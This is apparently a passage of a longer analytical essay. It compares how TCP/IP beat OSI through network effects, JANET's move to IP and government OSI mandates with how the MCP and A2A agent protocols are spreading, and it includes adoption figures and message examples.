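A few hundred early users can decide which suite millions of later users choose. Suppose OSI is the better suite, with v_O = 10 and v_T = 7, and let b = 0.01. New users then choose TCP/IP if it leads by more than 3 / 0.01 = 300 users. With 1,000 users against OSI's 600, TCP/IP is worth 7 + 10 = 17 to the next user and OSI is worth 10 + 6 = 16. The next user chooses TCP/IP, which increases its lead to 401 and makes it more attractive to the user after that. If OSI had 800 users instead, it would be worth 18, so the next user would choose OSI and make it more attractive to later users.

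The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The model also assumes that the millionth user is worth as much to a newcomer as the tenth. Metcalfe's law, which holds that a network's value grows with the square of its number of users, rests on the same assumption. If each of n users gains b·n, together they gain b·n². But most people want to reach a limited group, so a large lead among strangers may matter less than a small lead among colleagues. Gateways also weaken the effect, because they let users of one suite reach some users of the other.

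A software company deciding whether to support MCP faces the same kind of choice, where v is the quality of the protocol and n is the number of tools and applications that already use it.

### Why expecting OSI to win did not stop people installing TCP/IP

Equipment buyers care who will use each protocol suite over the next several years, as well as who uses it today. For most of the 1980s, expected future use favoured OSI. Metcalfe complained in 1989 that moving from TCP to OSI's TP4 had not been worth a ten-year wait, but still thought OSI was "now inevitable". Even Cerf said in 1990 that OSI "eventually will get there". Rutter thinks support for OSI was perhaps strongest as the 1990s began. By then the Internet already had more than 150,000 hosts.

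An extension of the model suggests how both could be true. Suppose a university is planning for five years. TCP/IP is worth 12 a year to it, starting now. OSI will be worth 20 a year once suitable products go on sale, because everyone expects it to win.

| Delay before OSI arrives | Use TCP/IP for all five years | Wait for OSI | Use TCP/IP, then switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 60 | 80 | 92, less the cost of switching |
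| 2 years | 60 | 60 | 84, less the cost of switching |
| 3 years | 60 | 40 | 76, less the cost of switching |

Waiting is better than staying with TCP/IP only if OSI arrives in less than two years. But in every row, installing TCP/IP as a stopgap is better than waiting, as long as the later switch is not too expensive. So a firm believer in OSI still had a good reason to install TCP/IP, particularly if it came free with Unix. Aston University and the Polytechnic of Central London did much the same in the late 1980s, using TCP/IP while supporting the plan for British universities to move to OSI. Each stopgap also gave TCP/IP another user, which made switching to OSI less attractive to everyone else.

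### The British universities

JANET is a good place to test the model because the people who ran it had money, a working network and a firm commitment to OSI. The network used X.25, with British protocols for mail and file transfer that were meant to be temporary. These were known as the Coloured Books, after the covers of their specifications. In the late 1980s the universities' funders gave the Joint Network Team, which set technical policy, £2 million for the transition to OSI, and approved £5 million over five years to upgrade the X.25 network. TCP/IP was therefore competing with an established X.25 network that was officially due to move to OSI but had not yet done so.

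Computer scientists regularly asked the Joint Network Team for TCP/IP, and the team refused. It lacked the resources to run another service, and many of its members thought OSI was technically superior and more open. Willie Black, a former head of the team, later recalled "a lot of very ingrained positions".

But more and more of the people British researchers wanted to reach were on the Internet. Physicists at Glasgow, for example, needed to use computers at the particle accelerators in Geneva and Hamburg. A gateway translated mail between JANET and the Internet, but it struggled with the growing traffic. In 1989 JANET got a transatlantic link to NSFNET, known as the Fat Pipe, which soon filled up, according to *happy birthday janet* by Jisc, which now runs JANET. *Communications Network*, in the University of East Anglia's computing archive, describes the pressure from users to join the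 American network as "impossible to resist".

Scientists also wanted the X Window System, which let a program on a distant supercomputer display its results on a researcher's workstation. It was written for Unix and ran over TCP/IP. The Joint Network Team found that it could be made to run over OSI, but manufacturers saw the work as a British niche and would not support it. Robert Day, who managed the new Internet service on JANET, called X Windows the "straw that broke the camels back".

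The funders agreed to a trial in March 1991 but gave it no money, so the team named it Shoestring. People at about fifteen institutions donated time and equipment. JANET's switches understood only X.25, so the engineers put each IP datagram inside X.25 packets, sent it across the network and unwrapped it at the other end. By November, eight months into the trial, IP traffic had overtaken JANET's own X.25 traffic and the service had become official. The University of Cambridge's *Progress* (2014) gives the same order of events in its notes on an email from the time about connecting the university's astronomers.

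Rutter's figures show how quickly the new service grew.

| Measure | Start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | 5,800, two weeks after the official launch | 16,800, within five months |
| University and other academic domains | 19, two weeks after the launch | 81, within five months |
| Monthly traffic | 26 gigabytes, August 1991 | 96 gigabytes, January 1992 |

Within six months of the launch, 80 per cent of universities had switched from X.25 to TCP/IP. Lottor's survey, which used a different method and also counted companies, found that the number of British hosts rose by 139 per cent in the last three months of 1991.

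JANET's users changed protocol faster than its operators replaced the equipment. In August 1993 Kevin Hoadley, who worked on the IP service, told a European mailing list that almost all British IP traffic had still been running on top of X.25, and that most of the backbone had begun to carry IP directly only the day before (Hoadley, 1993). JANET closed its X.25 service in August 1997.

This roughly fits the model. The Internet had 376,000 hosts at the start of 1991, while JANET had only a little over 1,000 a few years earlier. Even a researcher who thought the Coloured Books were better would have had good reason to switch. But people probably changed their minds more slowly than the speed of the switch suggests. Many had wanted TCP/IP for years, and the trial removed the obstacle.

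X Windows complicates the test because its users wanted the program itself as well as people to talk to. In the model, this raises v_T, the value of TCP/IP on its own. But manufacturers would not adapt X Windows to OSI because they expected too few customers there. This is an indirect network effect, in which more users attract more software, which attracts more users. So v_T depended partly on n_T, and the model understates the advantage of a head start by treating them as separate.

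The Rutherford Appleton Laboratory, one of the main sites on JANET, is a harder test. In January 1991, two months before the Shoestring trial, DECnet carried 75 per cent of the laboratory's traffic and IP carried 20 per cent. All other protocols, including the Coloured Books, carried the remaining 5 per cent. DECnet belonged to a single company and had far fewer users worldwide than TCP/IP. The physicists' largest network, an international DECnet, had a little over 10,000 nodes in 1989.

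Paul Bryant, the laboratory's head of communications, attributed the DECnet traffic to the laboratory's DEC VAX computers exchanging data over Ethernet. The number of Internet hosts in California was irrelevant to people sharing files with a machine down the corridor. The relevant n is the number of people a user wants to reach, which can be very different from the worldwide total. The percentages also measure traffic, so a few machines copying large files could count for more than hundreds of people sending mail.

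To explain the IP traffic, Bryant called IP "the natural choice" for Unix machines and said that IP systems were "very easy to mount and use", while SNA, X.25 and the Coloured Books were more complicated. These reasons had little to do with network effects. If most users agreed with him, TCP/IP was the better choice for them even before they considered who else used it. Although the model shows that a worse suite could have won, the British evidence does not establish that TCP/IP was worse.

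### Did the head start matter more than procedure?

Noel Chiappa, who worked on early Internet routers at MIT, wrote in a mailing-list reply to IEEE Spectrum that Russell's history was accurate but paid too much attention to how the standards were made. He said ordinary users "didn't give two hoots" whether OSI had too many transport protocols or whether the IETF worked better than ISO. They wanted to communicate, and many people were already on the Internet, so the choice was fairly obvious. In his view, TCP/IP was already ahead at almost any date one might choose as the start of the race.

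A head start alone does not explain TCP/IP's success, because IBM's SNA had a much bigger one and did not become the world's standard. Rival computer makers had little reason to adopt a protocol that IBM controlled, and customers with mixed equipment could not rely on it. A head start seems to have been decisive only between suites that any company could implement, which in practice meant TCP/IP and OSI.

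ISO's slow procedures also let TCP/IP's lead grow. ISO published the reference model in 1984, and in October of that year the Internet had only 1,024 hosts. If OSI products that worked together had gone on sale then, their makers would have had a small lead to overcome. By 1989 and 1990, when workshops were trying to reconcile OSI's two network services, the Internet had more than a hundred times as many hosts. Chiappa is probably right about what users cared about, but ISO's delays gave them several more years to join the Internet.

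Buyers who already had TCP/IP could also insist on keeping it. Miles Fidelman, who helped design the US military's network at BBN, recalled in the same discussion of IEEE Spectrum's article that military tenders required TCP/IP as well as OSI. Few suppliers delivered an OSI product that worked. Fidelman was convinced that Wang, once the Army's main computer supplier, went out of business because it kept putting off TCP/IP. This is one engineer's opinion, and Wang had other problems, but it shows how ignoring an installed base could hurt a supplier.

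### Who paid for the head start

A more serious objection is that the government, not users, created the lead. ARPA paid for the software and required its contractors to use it, and the NSF built a national network that required TCP/IP. Until about 1988, many American researchers could either use TCP/IP at the government's expense or have no connection. On this view, the model describes what happened after the government had chosen n_T.

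This is largely right for the early years. The Internet probably would not have reached 28,000 hosts by the end of 1987 without public money. But governments subsidised OSI too. The British government paid for the transition to OSI and gave nothing to the IP trial, yet the universities still chose IP. In the United States, the NSF's backbone carried OSI's datagram protocol alongside IP from August 1990, but few people used the OSI protocol. By then the Internet had about 300,000 hosts, and an OSI user would have had hardly anyone to send a message to.

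The American agencies paid for programs that other people could copy and a network that researchers could use immediately, so each grant helped bring in users the government had not paid for. Much of the British money, by contrast, went into preparing for products that had not yet arrived.

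## How MCP and A2A work, and how they spread

MCP connects an AI application to tools and data, while A2A lets one agent hand a task to another. Anthropic released MCP and Google released A2A much as Berkeley had released TCP/IP, with working software that anyone could copy. They also published the specifications for free. But this time companies paid for the work, and the protocols spread in months.

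### One request over MCP

A language model on its own only produces text, as Rijo notes in *Explaining MCP* (2026). If a user wants it to check a calendar, the software around the model has to fetch the information. Without a shared protocol, connecting five applications to ten services could take 50 separate connectors (5 × 10). With MCP, each application and each service needs only its own MCP software, for a total of 15 pieces (5 + 10).

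*AgentBound* (2025), a paper on limiting what agents can do, describes the roles of the host, client and server in an MCP exchange. The host is the application a person uses, such as a chat assistant or a code editor. It passes text to and from the model and enforces the user's permissions. A client inside the host manages the connection to a server, which offers tools and data. The server can run on the user's computer or on a remote one.

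Suppose someone asks an assistant when a colleague called Priya is free on Tuesday. The client first sends the calendar server a request named `tools/list`. The server replies with the name of each tool, a description in ordinary language and the arguments it needs. The host gives this list to the model together with the user's question. The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments, and the client sends the server a message like this one:

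```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "find_free_time",
    "arguments": { "person": "Priya", "day": "2026-12-08" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "example-assistant", "version": "2.1"
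      }
    }
  }
}
```

The first line refers to JSON-RPC, an older and more general format for asking another program to do something. The part labelled `_meta` gives the version of MCP, the optional features the client supports, and the client's name. The server checks the calendar and returns the free times in a reply with the same `id`, so the client can match it to the request. The host adds the reply to the model's input, and the model then answers the user or calls another tool.

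MCP covers the messages between client and server but very little of what happens inside the host. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) points out that developers get no conventions for configuring servers or for human oversight. Each assistant's developers therefore decide whether it asks the user before calling a tool.

### The July 2026 revision

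Until July 2026, an MCP client had to send an `initialize` request before it could make any other. The client and server used this exchange to agree on a protocol version and a set of features. A remote server could then issue a session ID, which the client had to include in every later request.

This was awkward for large services, which run many copies of a server and send each request to whichever copy is free. If a request reached a copy that had no record of the session, it failed. The new version, published on 28 July, has no handshake and no sessions. Each request carries everything the server needs, as in the sample above, so any copy can answer it. *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), gives this as the main reason to welcome the new version. The AAIF is the Linux Foundation fund that now hosts both protocols.

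The change resembles a move from virtual circuits to datagrams, but only for MCP's own messages. A remote client usually still reaches the server over a TCP connection.

The revision also made it easier to keep features out of the core protocol. Tasks, which hand)les long jobs, and MCP Apps, which lets a server show the user an interactive display, are now extensions with their own version numbers. Developers of simple servers can ignore them. OSI's options were dangerous because two products could make incompatible choices about something both needed. MCP's extensions are less dangerous as long as two products can exchange basic requests using only the core.

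Finally, a client can send a `server/discover` request to find out directly which versions a server supports. It may well need to, because a client that supports only the new version cannot connect to a server that supports only the old one.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, measured how many servers had changed. They randomly selected 1,000 remote server entries from MCP's official registry and sent each server one request in the new style and one in the old. They did this about three months after the revision and again a month later, without logging in or calling any tools.

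| Response | 24 October 2026 | 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Old version only | 499 | 400 |
| Both versions | 98 | 123 |
| New version only | 29 | 26 |
| Refused without a login | 292 | 275 |
| Unreachable | 40 | 119 |
| Other | 42 | 57 |

Among the servers that reported a version, the share with only the old one fell from 80 to 73 per cent. Part of this fall came from old servers that stopped responding, 46 of them at a single host. A better measure is how many servers added the new version. Of the 422 that showed only the old version in October and still reported a version in November, 27 had added the new one, 16 of them under one domain. That count may be too high, because 17 of the 27 had rejected the new-style request in October because it lacked a login, and may already have supported the new version.

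So very few operators upgraded their servers that month. They had little reason to hurry, since the specification allows a server to support both versions and sets no date for retiring the old one. Wang and colleagues advise clients to keep the old handshake as a fallback. Unlike a machine with only one of OSI's network services, an MCP client can try one version and then the other. Programmers have to write some extra code to handle the split, but it need not cut off their users.

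### One task over A2A

A2A lets a client give work to a remote agent and see what it sends back, but not its reasoning, memory or tools. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) describes the steps. For example, a travel agency's assistant might ask a railway's agent to rebook a party of twelve after a train is cancelled.

1. The assistant fetches the railway's Agent Card, a file that companies normally put at a fixed address on their websites, ending in `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. The card lists the agent's skills, the addresses where it accepts messages and the ways a client can log in.
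2. The assistant logs in and calls `SendMessage` with its request. A message can contain text, files or structured data.
3. The railway's agent could reply at once, but rebooking takes time, so it creates a task with its own identifier. The task's status is `SUBMITTED` and then `WORKING`.
4. The next train has only ten seats left. The agent changes the status to `INPUT_REQUIRED` and asks whether it may split the party.
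5. The assistant checks with its user and sends the answer, quoting the task's identifier. The status returns to `WORKING`.
6. The agent marks the task `COMPLETED` and returns the new tickets as an artifact, A2A's word for a finished piece of work.

While the assistant waits, it can check the status periodically, keep a connection open for updates, or give the railway's agent a web address to send updates to. A task can also end as `FAILED`, `CANCELED` or `REJECTED`.

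Eon, a cloud data company, had to move three specialist agents out of its main assistant and run them separately. Its engineers chose A2A so that they did not have to design a set of messages for each agent. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, they say they would choose it again, although it did not carry the identity of the person asking and they ran into several other problems. The foundation has an interest in publishing satisfied customers, but this account is more convincing than most because it includes so many complaints.

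### What A2A 1.0 broke

In March 2026 A2A reached version 1.0, which changed many of the names that existing programs relied on. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, lists the differences, including these:

| Before 1.0 | In 1.0 |
|---|---|
| A client asks for work with `message/send` | It uses `SendMessage` |
| A task's status is `working` or `completed` | It is `TASK_STATE_WORKING` or `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED` |
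| A label named `kind` gives the type of each part of a message | The name of the field, such as `text`, gives the type |
| The Agent Card has one main address | It lists an address for each way of connecting |

Even small changes like these can break a program, because programs compare such words exactly. A client that waits for the word `completed` will not recognize that a task has finished when its state is `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED`.

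The project's software kits, which are ready-made code for particular programming languages, can still handle the previous version. Not all of them were ready when the new version came out. The JavaScript kit reached 1.0 on 22 July, four months after the specification. IBM's *What are AI agent protocols?* warns companies that adopt agent protocols early to expect breaking changes like this.

A2A also includes optional formats, as OSI did. A program can send the same request in any of three formats, and a client and an agent with no format in common cannot communicate. The Agent Card makes this easier to manage by listing the formats the agent accepts in order of preference. Clients also send their protocol version, and a server that does not support it returns an error identifying the mismatch.

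### How competitors came to share the protocols

Anthropic published MCP on 25 November 2024. Its most important early adopter was OpenAI, a direct competitor. According to Dubach (2026), in *MCP vs A2A in 2026*, OpenAI added support to its kit for building agents in March 2025 and to ChatGPT, through a developer mode, that September. Microsoft and Google had also added support by April 2025, according to VentureBeat's *Google's Agent2Agent interoperability protocol aims to standardize agentic communication*.

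Rival computer makers had avoided IBM's SNA because IBM controlled it, but OpenAI adopted MCP while Anthropic still controlled it, nine months before Anthropic gave it to the AAIF in December 2025. Neutral ownership therefore cannot explain OpenAI's decision, although OpenAI may have expected a neutral owner to take over later. It probably helped that OpenAI could use the specification and code without paying Anthropic or buying its models.

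OpenAI also didn't face a large installed base. *How are AI Agents used?*, a research summary from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports only about 5,000 published MCP tools in early 2025. OpenAI's decision probably influenced later adopters, because anyone who wrote an MCP server could now expect to reach both OpenAI's and Anthropic's users. Early users also influence later ones in the model of the two protocol suites.

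Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025, naming more than 50 technology partners, and gave it to the Linux Foundation on 23 June. By then, the Linux Foundation claimed that more than 100 companies supported it.

IBM had a competing design, the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), which did much the same job. In August 2025 its developers stopped working on it separately and began contributing their ideas to A2A. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) still listed ACP among the current protocols that October, but BeeAI, IBM's software for building agents, now supports A2A.

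INWG's failed 1975 compromise required both sides to adopt a third design. IBM's retreat was simpler because Google's side could keep its existing protocol.

In August 2026 A2A moved from its own project at the Linux Foundation to the AAIF. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported the move on 17 August, and A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) confirmed it ten days later. Agentic AI Foundation's *Projects* now lists ten projects, including MCP and A2A. The AAIF's rules leave technical decisions largely to each project.

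### Tools, downloads and users

The most detailed figures on MCP come from a 2026 study by Merlin Stein, which AISI has summarized. The study tracked public collections of MCP servers from November 2024 to February 2026 and found 177,436 tools. *177,000 MCP Tools and the Action-Tool Explosion* (2026) reports 19,388 servers, an average of about nine tools per server.

The number of published tools grew roughly 35-fold in the last year of the study, and downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million. Software development and other computing work accounted for 67 per cent of the tools and 90 per cent of the downloads. "Action" tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Their share of downloads rose from about a quarter to 65 per cent over the whole period.

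A published tool may have no users. Counts of tools also depend heavily on a few suppliers with long catalogues. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* mentions that Zapier, a company that links web services, advertises 30,000 tools by itself.

Downloads are a closer measure of use, but they can overstate or understate it. An automated testing system may download the same server every time a programmer changes a line of code, which inflates the total. People can also use a remote server without downloading it, and the total misses that use. AISI also warns that its geographical figures probably lean towards Western countries because of who uses the Python Package Index, a public library of Python software.

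A much larger number often appears in articles about MCP. Dubach cites 97 million downloads a month and more than 10,000 servers. These are downloads of kits for writing MCP software, not of finished servers, so they can't be compared with AISI's 14 million. Dubach says MCP reached both figures before A2A launched in April 2025. This is hard to believe because AISI found only about 5,000 tools early that year, which at nine tools per server would mean fewer than 600 servers. Both figures probably date from late 2025.

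*A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) found 33,319 MCP projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing software. Growth peaked in March 2026, so the fastest phase may already be over. Majeed and colleagues found and studied 1,723 applications that use MCP servers. That is far fewer than the tens of thousands of servers, but a single application such as ChatGPT can have hundreds of millions of users.

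Wang and colleagues contacted the servers themselves, which makes their survey the nearest equivalent to Lottor's counts of Internet hosts. In October 2026 the official registry held 49,562 records. About 31,300 were active entries with a usable web address, and 63 per cent of the sample answered in some version of MCP without a login. That suggests nearly 20,000 working servers open to anyone, plus others that require a login. The total may overstate the number of organisations involved, because some list many servers. Like Lottor's counts, it does not show how much anyone uses the servers.

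The evidence for A2A's adoption is thinner. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* reports growing use by companies and support in the major cloud platforms, but its headline figure is the number of supporters rather than users. Announcing support takes very little effort, and OSI's backers could have compiled a far more impressive list in the late 1980s.

A count of Agent Cards is more useful, because a company has to publish something on its website to be included. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, an undated page from the directory APIs.io, lists 421 providers with a card, and 258 of those cards fully meet the A2A 1.0 specification. A valid card does not prove that another agent has sent the provider's agent a task. An outside directory also cannot count agents that companies use only internally, as Eon may do.

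The least favourable figure in circulation on A2A adoption, that "only 5 of 22 AI firms" use it, comes from a picture caption in Rijo's article on the protocol. The caption does not name the 22 firms or explain what counted as using A2A, so the figure is weak evidence. It could mean that five firms build A2A into their products, or only that five mention it in their documentation.

On this evidence, MCP is used far more than A2A. The gap between tens of thousands of listed servers and a few hundred Agent Cards is too large to be easily explained by differences in method. A2A is not necessarily losing to MCP, though, because most MCP users do not yet have two agents that need to communicate.

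### Which protocols are rivals

MCP and A2A are mostly layers rather than rivals, because a developer who adopts one may still need the other in the same product. The railway's agent, for example, could receive its task over A2A and then search the timetable over MCP.

MCP and A2A do overlap, however. A developer can put an entire agent behind an MCP server and offer it as a tool, and MCP's Tasks extension makes this more practical for long jobs. If most developers find this good enough, A2A will lose much of its purpose without anyone having designed a replacement.

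At least a dozen other protocols are competing for developers' attention. David Mooter, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Branscombe that the field was in a "land grab". The table groups the main protocols by what they do.

| Protocol | Job | Started by | Relation to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) | Passes work between agents | IBM | Former rival of A2A |
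| Agent Network Protocol (ANP) | Lets agents identify and talk to each other across the open Internet | An open-source community | Rival of A2A |
| AGNTCY | Helps agents find and identify each other | Cisco and partners | Layer alongside A2A |
| Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) | Helps agents find tools and other agents | Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face | Rival of AGNTCY's directory |
| Agent Transport Protocol (AGTP) | Carries agents' messages in place of HTTP, the web's protocol | An independent proposal | Layer beneath, and rival of HTTP |
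| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Lets agents buy from shops | OpenAI and Stripe | Layer above |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Lets agents buy from shops | Google and retail partners | Rival of the Agentic Commerce Protocol |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Handles an agent's authority to pay | Google | Layer above |
| AG-UI and A2UI | Connect agents to what the user sees on screen | Separate projects | Layers above |

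Google's *Developer's Guide to AI Agent Protocols* (Saboo and Overholt, 2026) presents MCP, A2A and several of the commerce and display protocols as parts of one system, using them to build an agent that manages supplies for a restaurant. This is good evidence that the protocols can work together. But both writers work for Google, and Google started several of the protocols, so it has an obvious interest in developers adopting the whole set.

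There is less agreement on how agents should find each other. A2A specifies what an Agent Card contains but has no standard way to search a directory of cards. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham et al., 2025) compares five approaches to discovery, including MCP's central registry, A2A's reliance on each agent to publish its own description, and AGNTCY's directory, which is spread over many computers.

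Branscombe observes that whoever controls how agents find services can influence which services they find, much as a search engine does. That could make the discovery layer valuable to own. Cisco, which started AGNTCY, has also contributed to ARD, perhaps to have a place in whichever wins.

The clearest rivalry is in advertising, where AAMP and AdCP are competing sets of rules for agents that buy and sell advertising space. Jochen Schlosser, chief technology officer of the advertising firm Adform, estimates that a custom connection to a seller's platform takes 250 to 350 days of work, compared with 50 days using a shared standard (Rijo, 2026, *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale*).

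If he is roughly right, a single standard for what a deal should look like would be worth a lot to both sides. The industry has not settled on one, although it agrees on the lower layers. The test agents from the Interactive Advertising Bureau's technical arm, for example, use MCP as their main route and A2A for conversational queries.

### The comparison with TCP/IP

Ready-made code has helped MCP much as Berkeley's Unix helped TCP/IP. Majeed and colleagues found that 81 per cent of the applications they studied used an official MCP kit to talk to servers. Installing the kit saves a developer from writing most of the protocol code.

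If nearly everyone uses the official kits, ambiguities in MCP's specification could go unnoticed until someone writes a version from scratch. The Internet's rule requiring two independent implementations helped avoid this problem.

MCP has spread much faster than the Internet did. The Internet reached 56,000 hosts in October 1988, 14 years after Cerf and Kahn published their design. MCP's registry had nearly 50,000 records after 23 months. These counts are not equivalent, because a host was a whole computer, often with many users, while a registry record can be a small program that nobody has tried. Still, no plausible adjustment would eliminate the difference in speed.

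MCP and A2A could spread quickly in large part because they run on the existing TCP/IP internet. The NSF had to pay for telephone lines and switching equipment before most American researchers could exchange packets. A new MCP server needs only a computer that is already online, and its author can use web formats that most programmers know.

AI also helps write a growing share of MCP servers. AISI found signs of AI assistance in 6 per cent of those created in January 2025 and 55 per cent of those created a year later.

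Easier programming might also make a head start matter less. If an AI model can rewrite a server for a new protocol in an afternoon, switching takes little work, and a better protocol could overtake MCP more easily than OSI could have overtaken TCP/IP. But somebody still has to want the change. The operators in Wang and colleagues' sample had the same AI tools as everyone else, and most had not even upgraded to the next version of the protocol they already used.

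Because ARPA and the NSF paid for TCP/IP's early growth, they could attach conditions, as ARPA did when it made every ARPANET site switch to it in January 1983. The companies behind MCP can stop supporting an old version in their own products, but they don't pay for most MCP servers, so they can't order the servers' owners to upgrade. MCP took less than two years to reach the point where no single body could change everything at once, compared with about a decade for the Internet.

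## Government mandates for OSI, and official standards for agents today

ARPA could make the ARPANET's users switch to TCP/IP in 1983 because it ran the network and paid for much of their work. Within months, the Defense Department was under pressure to switch again, this time to OSI. It had made TCP its standard, while the National Bureau of Standards was proposing TP4, ISO's nearest equivalent, for all federal agencies. The two protocols were incompatible, so a manufacturer that wanted to sell to both military and civilian customers would need two products for the same job. In May 1983 the department and the bureau asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science and engineering, to resolve the disagreement.

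### The 1985 study of TCP and TP4

The council appointed ten engineers and managers from universities and companies such as DEC, IBM and Honeywell. One was Lawrence Landweber, who later criticised OSI's approach to testing. The committee published its findings as the National Research Council's *Transport Protocols for Department of Defense Data Networks* (1985). It first compared what each protocol offered to the programs that used it.

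| Point of comparison | TCP | TP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the data | A continuous stream of bytes | Separate blocks, each with a marked end |
| Limit on how much to send | Counted in bytes | Counted in segments |
| Incoming connections | A program must first ask to receive them | Each supplier decides how to handle them |
| Closing a connection | Delivers everything already sent | ISO's version disconnects at once |
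| Check for damaged data | A simple sum | A somewhat stronger calculation |

Most of these differences were minor, but the freedom suppliers had in handling incoming connections could cause trouble. One supplier's product might hold a request in a queue until a program was ready, while another's relied on an immediate answer. The two might never connect, even though both complied with the standard. Closing connections was also awkward, because the bureau's version of TP4 closed them as TCP did, unlike ISO's.

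ISO's datagram protocol did the same job as IP but arranged the header differently, so a machine using one could not read the other's messages. ISO also had no routing protocol yet, and the committee suggested adapting the military's.

The committee concluded that TCP and TP4 were functionally equivalent, with no important difference in security. It expected speed to depend mainly on how well programmers wrote and tuned the software. Converting the military's mail, file transfer and remote login programs to TP4 would take an experienced programmer about six months.

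The choice therefore depended on the market. The Defense Department accounted for about 3 per cent of the commercial computer base in the United States. Manufacturers could spread the cost of TP4 over far more customers, so the committee estimated that TP4 would cost the department 30 to 80 per cent less than TCP. It expected many suppliers to offer TP4 by mid-1986. It also predicted that American demand for TP4 would greatly exceed demand for TCP whatever the department did, and that few buyers abroad would want TCP.

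The committee considered three courses of action.

| Option | What the department would do | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accept TP4 alongside TCP immediately and prefer it for new networks | Earliest savings and fewest networks to convert | No large network had yet used TP4 |
| 2 | Announce that it intended to accept TP4, then test it for up to 18 months | Less risk | More TCP networks to convert, and the highest cost in the short term |
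| 3 | Keep TCP and postpone any decision indefinitely | Lowest cost and risk in the short term | Higher cost later, and poor links with NATO and other outside networks |

All the members recommended accepting TP4 and eventually using only it instead of TCP. A majority preferred the first option and a minority the second.

Donald Latham, the assistant secretary of defense responsible for communications, replied in April 1985. *A DoD Statement on the NRC Report* (Postel, 1985) reproduces his letter. Latham accepted the general policy of using international standards but noted that TP4 was not yet available as a proven commercial product. He asked for a transition plan based on the second option.

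Waiting was prudent, but it also helped TCP. The committee had warned that if the department delayed its decision until 1986, most of its networks in the late 1980s would use TCP. The military was adding networks quickly and needed a protocol for them while it waited for TP4.

### Where the forecast went wrong

The committee correctly predicted that the protocol with the larger market would be cheaper and better supported, but it wrongly expected that protocol to be TP4. Its evidence for TP4 was mostly promises. More than twenty companies had announced support, but most had not named a product or a date, and the committee knew of no supplier that had announced plans for ISO's datagram protocol. French and German government tenders had mentioned ISO's protocols for over a year, but bidders only had to state that they supported them.

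The committee had good evidence of TCP's growth. It reported more than 300 computers on the military's network, about 500 million packets a month on the ARPANET alone, and extensive use on local networks. It treated most of this use as a cost of conversion, but widespread use also gave the next customer a reason to choose TCP.

The committee's technical finding, that TCP and TP4 did much the same job, has held up better. If it is right, it is hard to attribute TCP's victory to a better transport protocol. But the committee compared TCP only with TP4 over datagrams, the combination that American engineers preferred. It thought ISO was unlikely to support a connection-oriented standard for joining networks soon. ISO ended up keeping both datagram and connection-oriented network services, so buyers faced a much messier choice than the one the committee had studied.

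### What GOSIP required

In July 1987, a Defense Department memorandum let military buyers specify OSI mail and file transfer alongside TCP/IP or in place of it. *A DoD Statement on Open Systems Interconnection Protocols* (Latham, 1988) made the memorandum public. Latham called the arrangement experimental, but he intended OSI to become a full standard once the civilian government had approved its own OSI profile, and the only compulsory suite two years after that.

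The Commerce Department issued the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile, or GOSIP, in August 1988, and it became binding on 15 August 1990. It gave every agency the same set of OSI options to buy.

Many people thought the rule would force agencies to abandon TCP/IP that August. Cerf and Mills (1990), in *Explaining the Role of GOSIP*, corrected them in the same month. Cerf was writing for the IAB and Mills for NIST, the bureau's new name. An agency planning to spend money on its network would have had to answer these questions:

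1. Does GOSIP cover the job? The first version covered only mail and file transfer. For anything else, the agency could buy what it liked.
2. Is this a new network or a major upgrade? An agency that was adding a few compatible machines to an existing network did not have to convert it.
3. Would OSI stop the agency from doing its work, or cost it far more than the government as a whole would save? If so, the head of the agency could grant a waiver.
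4. If none of these exceptions applied, the agency had to buy OSI products. It could still buy TCP/IP for the same network and use that.

The second version of NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991) still let agencies buy other protocols "for the indefinite future". It added remote login from a terminal, which TCP/IP users had already had for years, but agencies did not have to request it in new contracts until October 1992.

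NIST could not enforce the rule. Agencies had to send each waiver to NIST, notify two committees of Congress and publish a notice. They did not have to report whether anyone was using the OSI software they had bought.

### Europe's purchasing rules and research money

European governments adopted similar policies. In December 1986, Decision 87/95 of the Council of the European Communities required public buyers to refer to European or international standards when they ordered computer systems that had to exchange data. It exempted small contracts and let buyers depart from the standards to stay compatible with existing systems, provided they had a plan for adopting them later. Britain's Central Computer and Telecommunications Agency wrote its own GOSIP, and the European Procurement Handbook for Open Systems later offered public buyers common advice.

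Governments also used research funding to promote OSI. National governments and the European Commission paid for COSINE, a project to give Europe's researchers a common network based on OSI. Britain funded JANET's move to OSI as part of the same effort.

These policies made OSI look inevitable and probably persuaded some manufacturers to keep developing it. But the European rules, like the American one, governed what an organisation ordered and had little effect on what its staff did once the equipment arrived.

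### How agencies could buy OSI without using it

Suppose an agency bought 50 workstations in 1991 with both TCP/IP and OSI software. TCP/IP would immediately give its staff access to several hundred thousand computers. To use OSI mail, the agency would have to configure the software, register addresses, train its staff and find another organization that had done the same. The agency could comply with GOSIP without ever using the OSI software.

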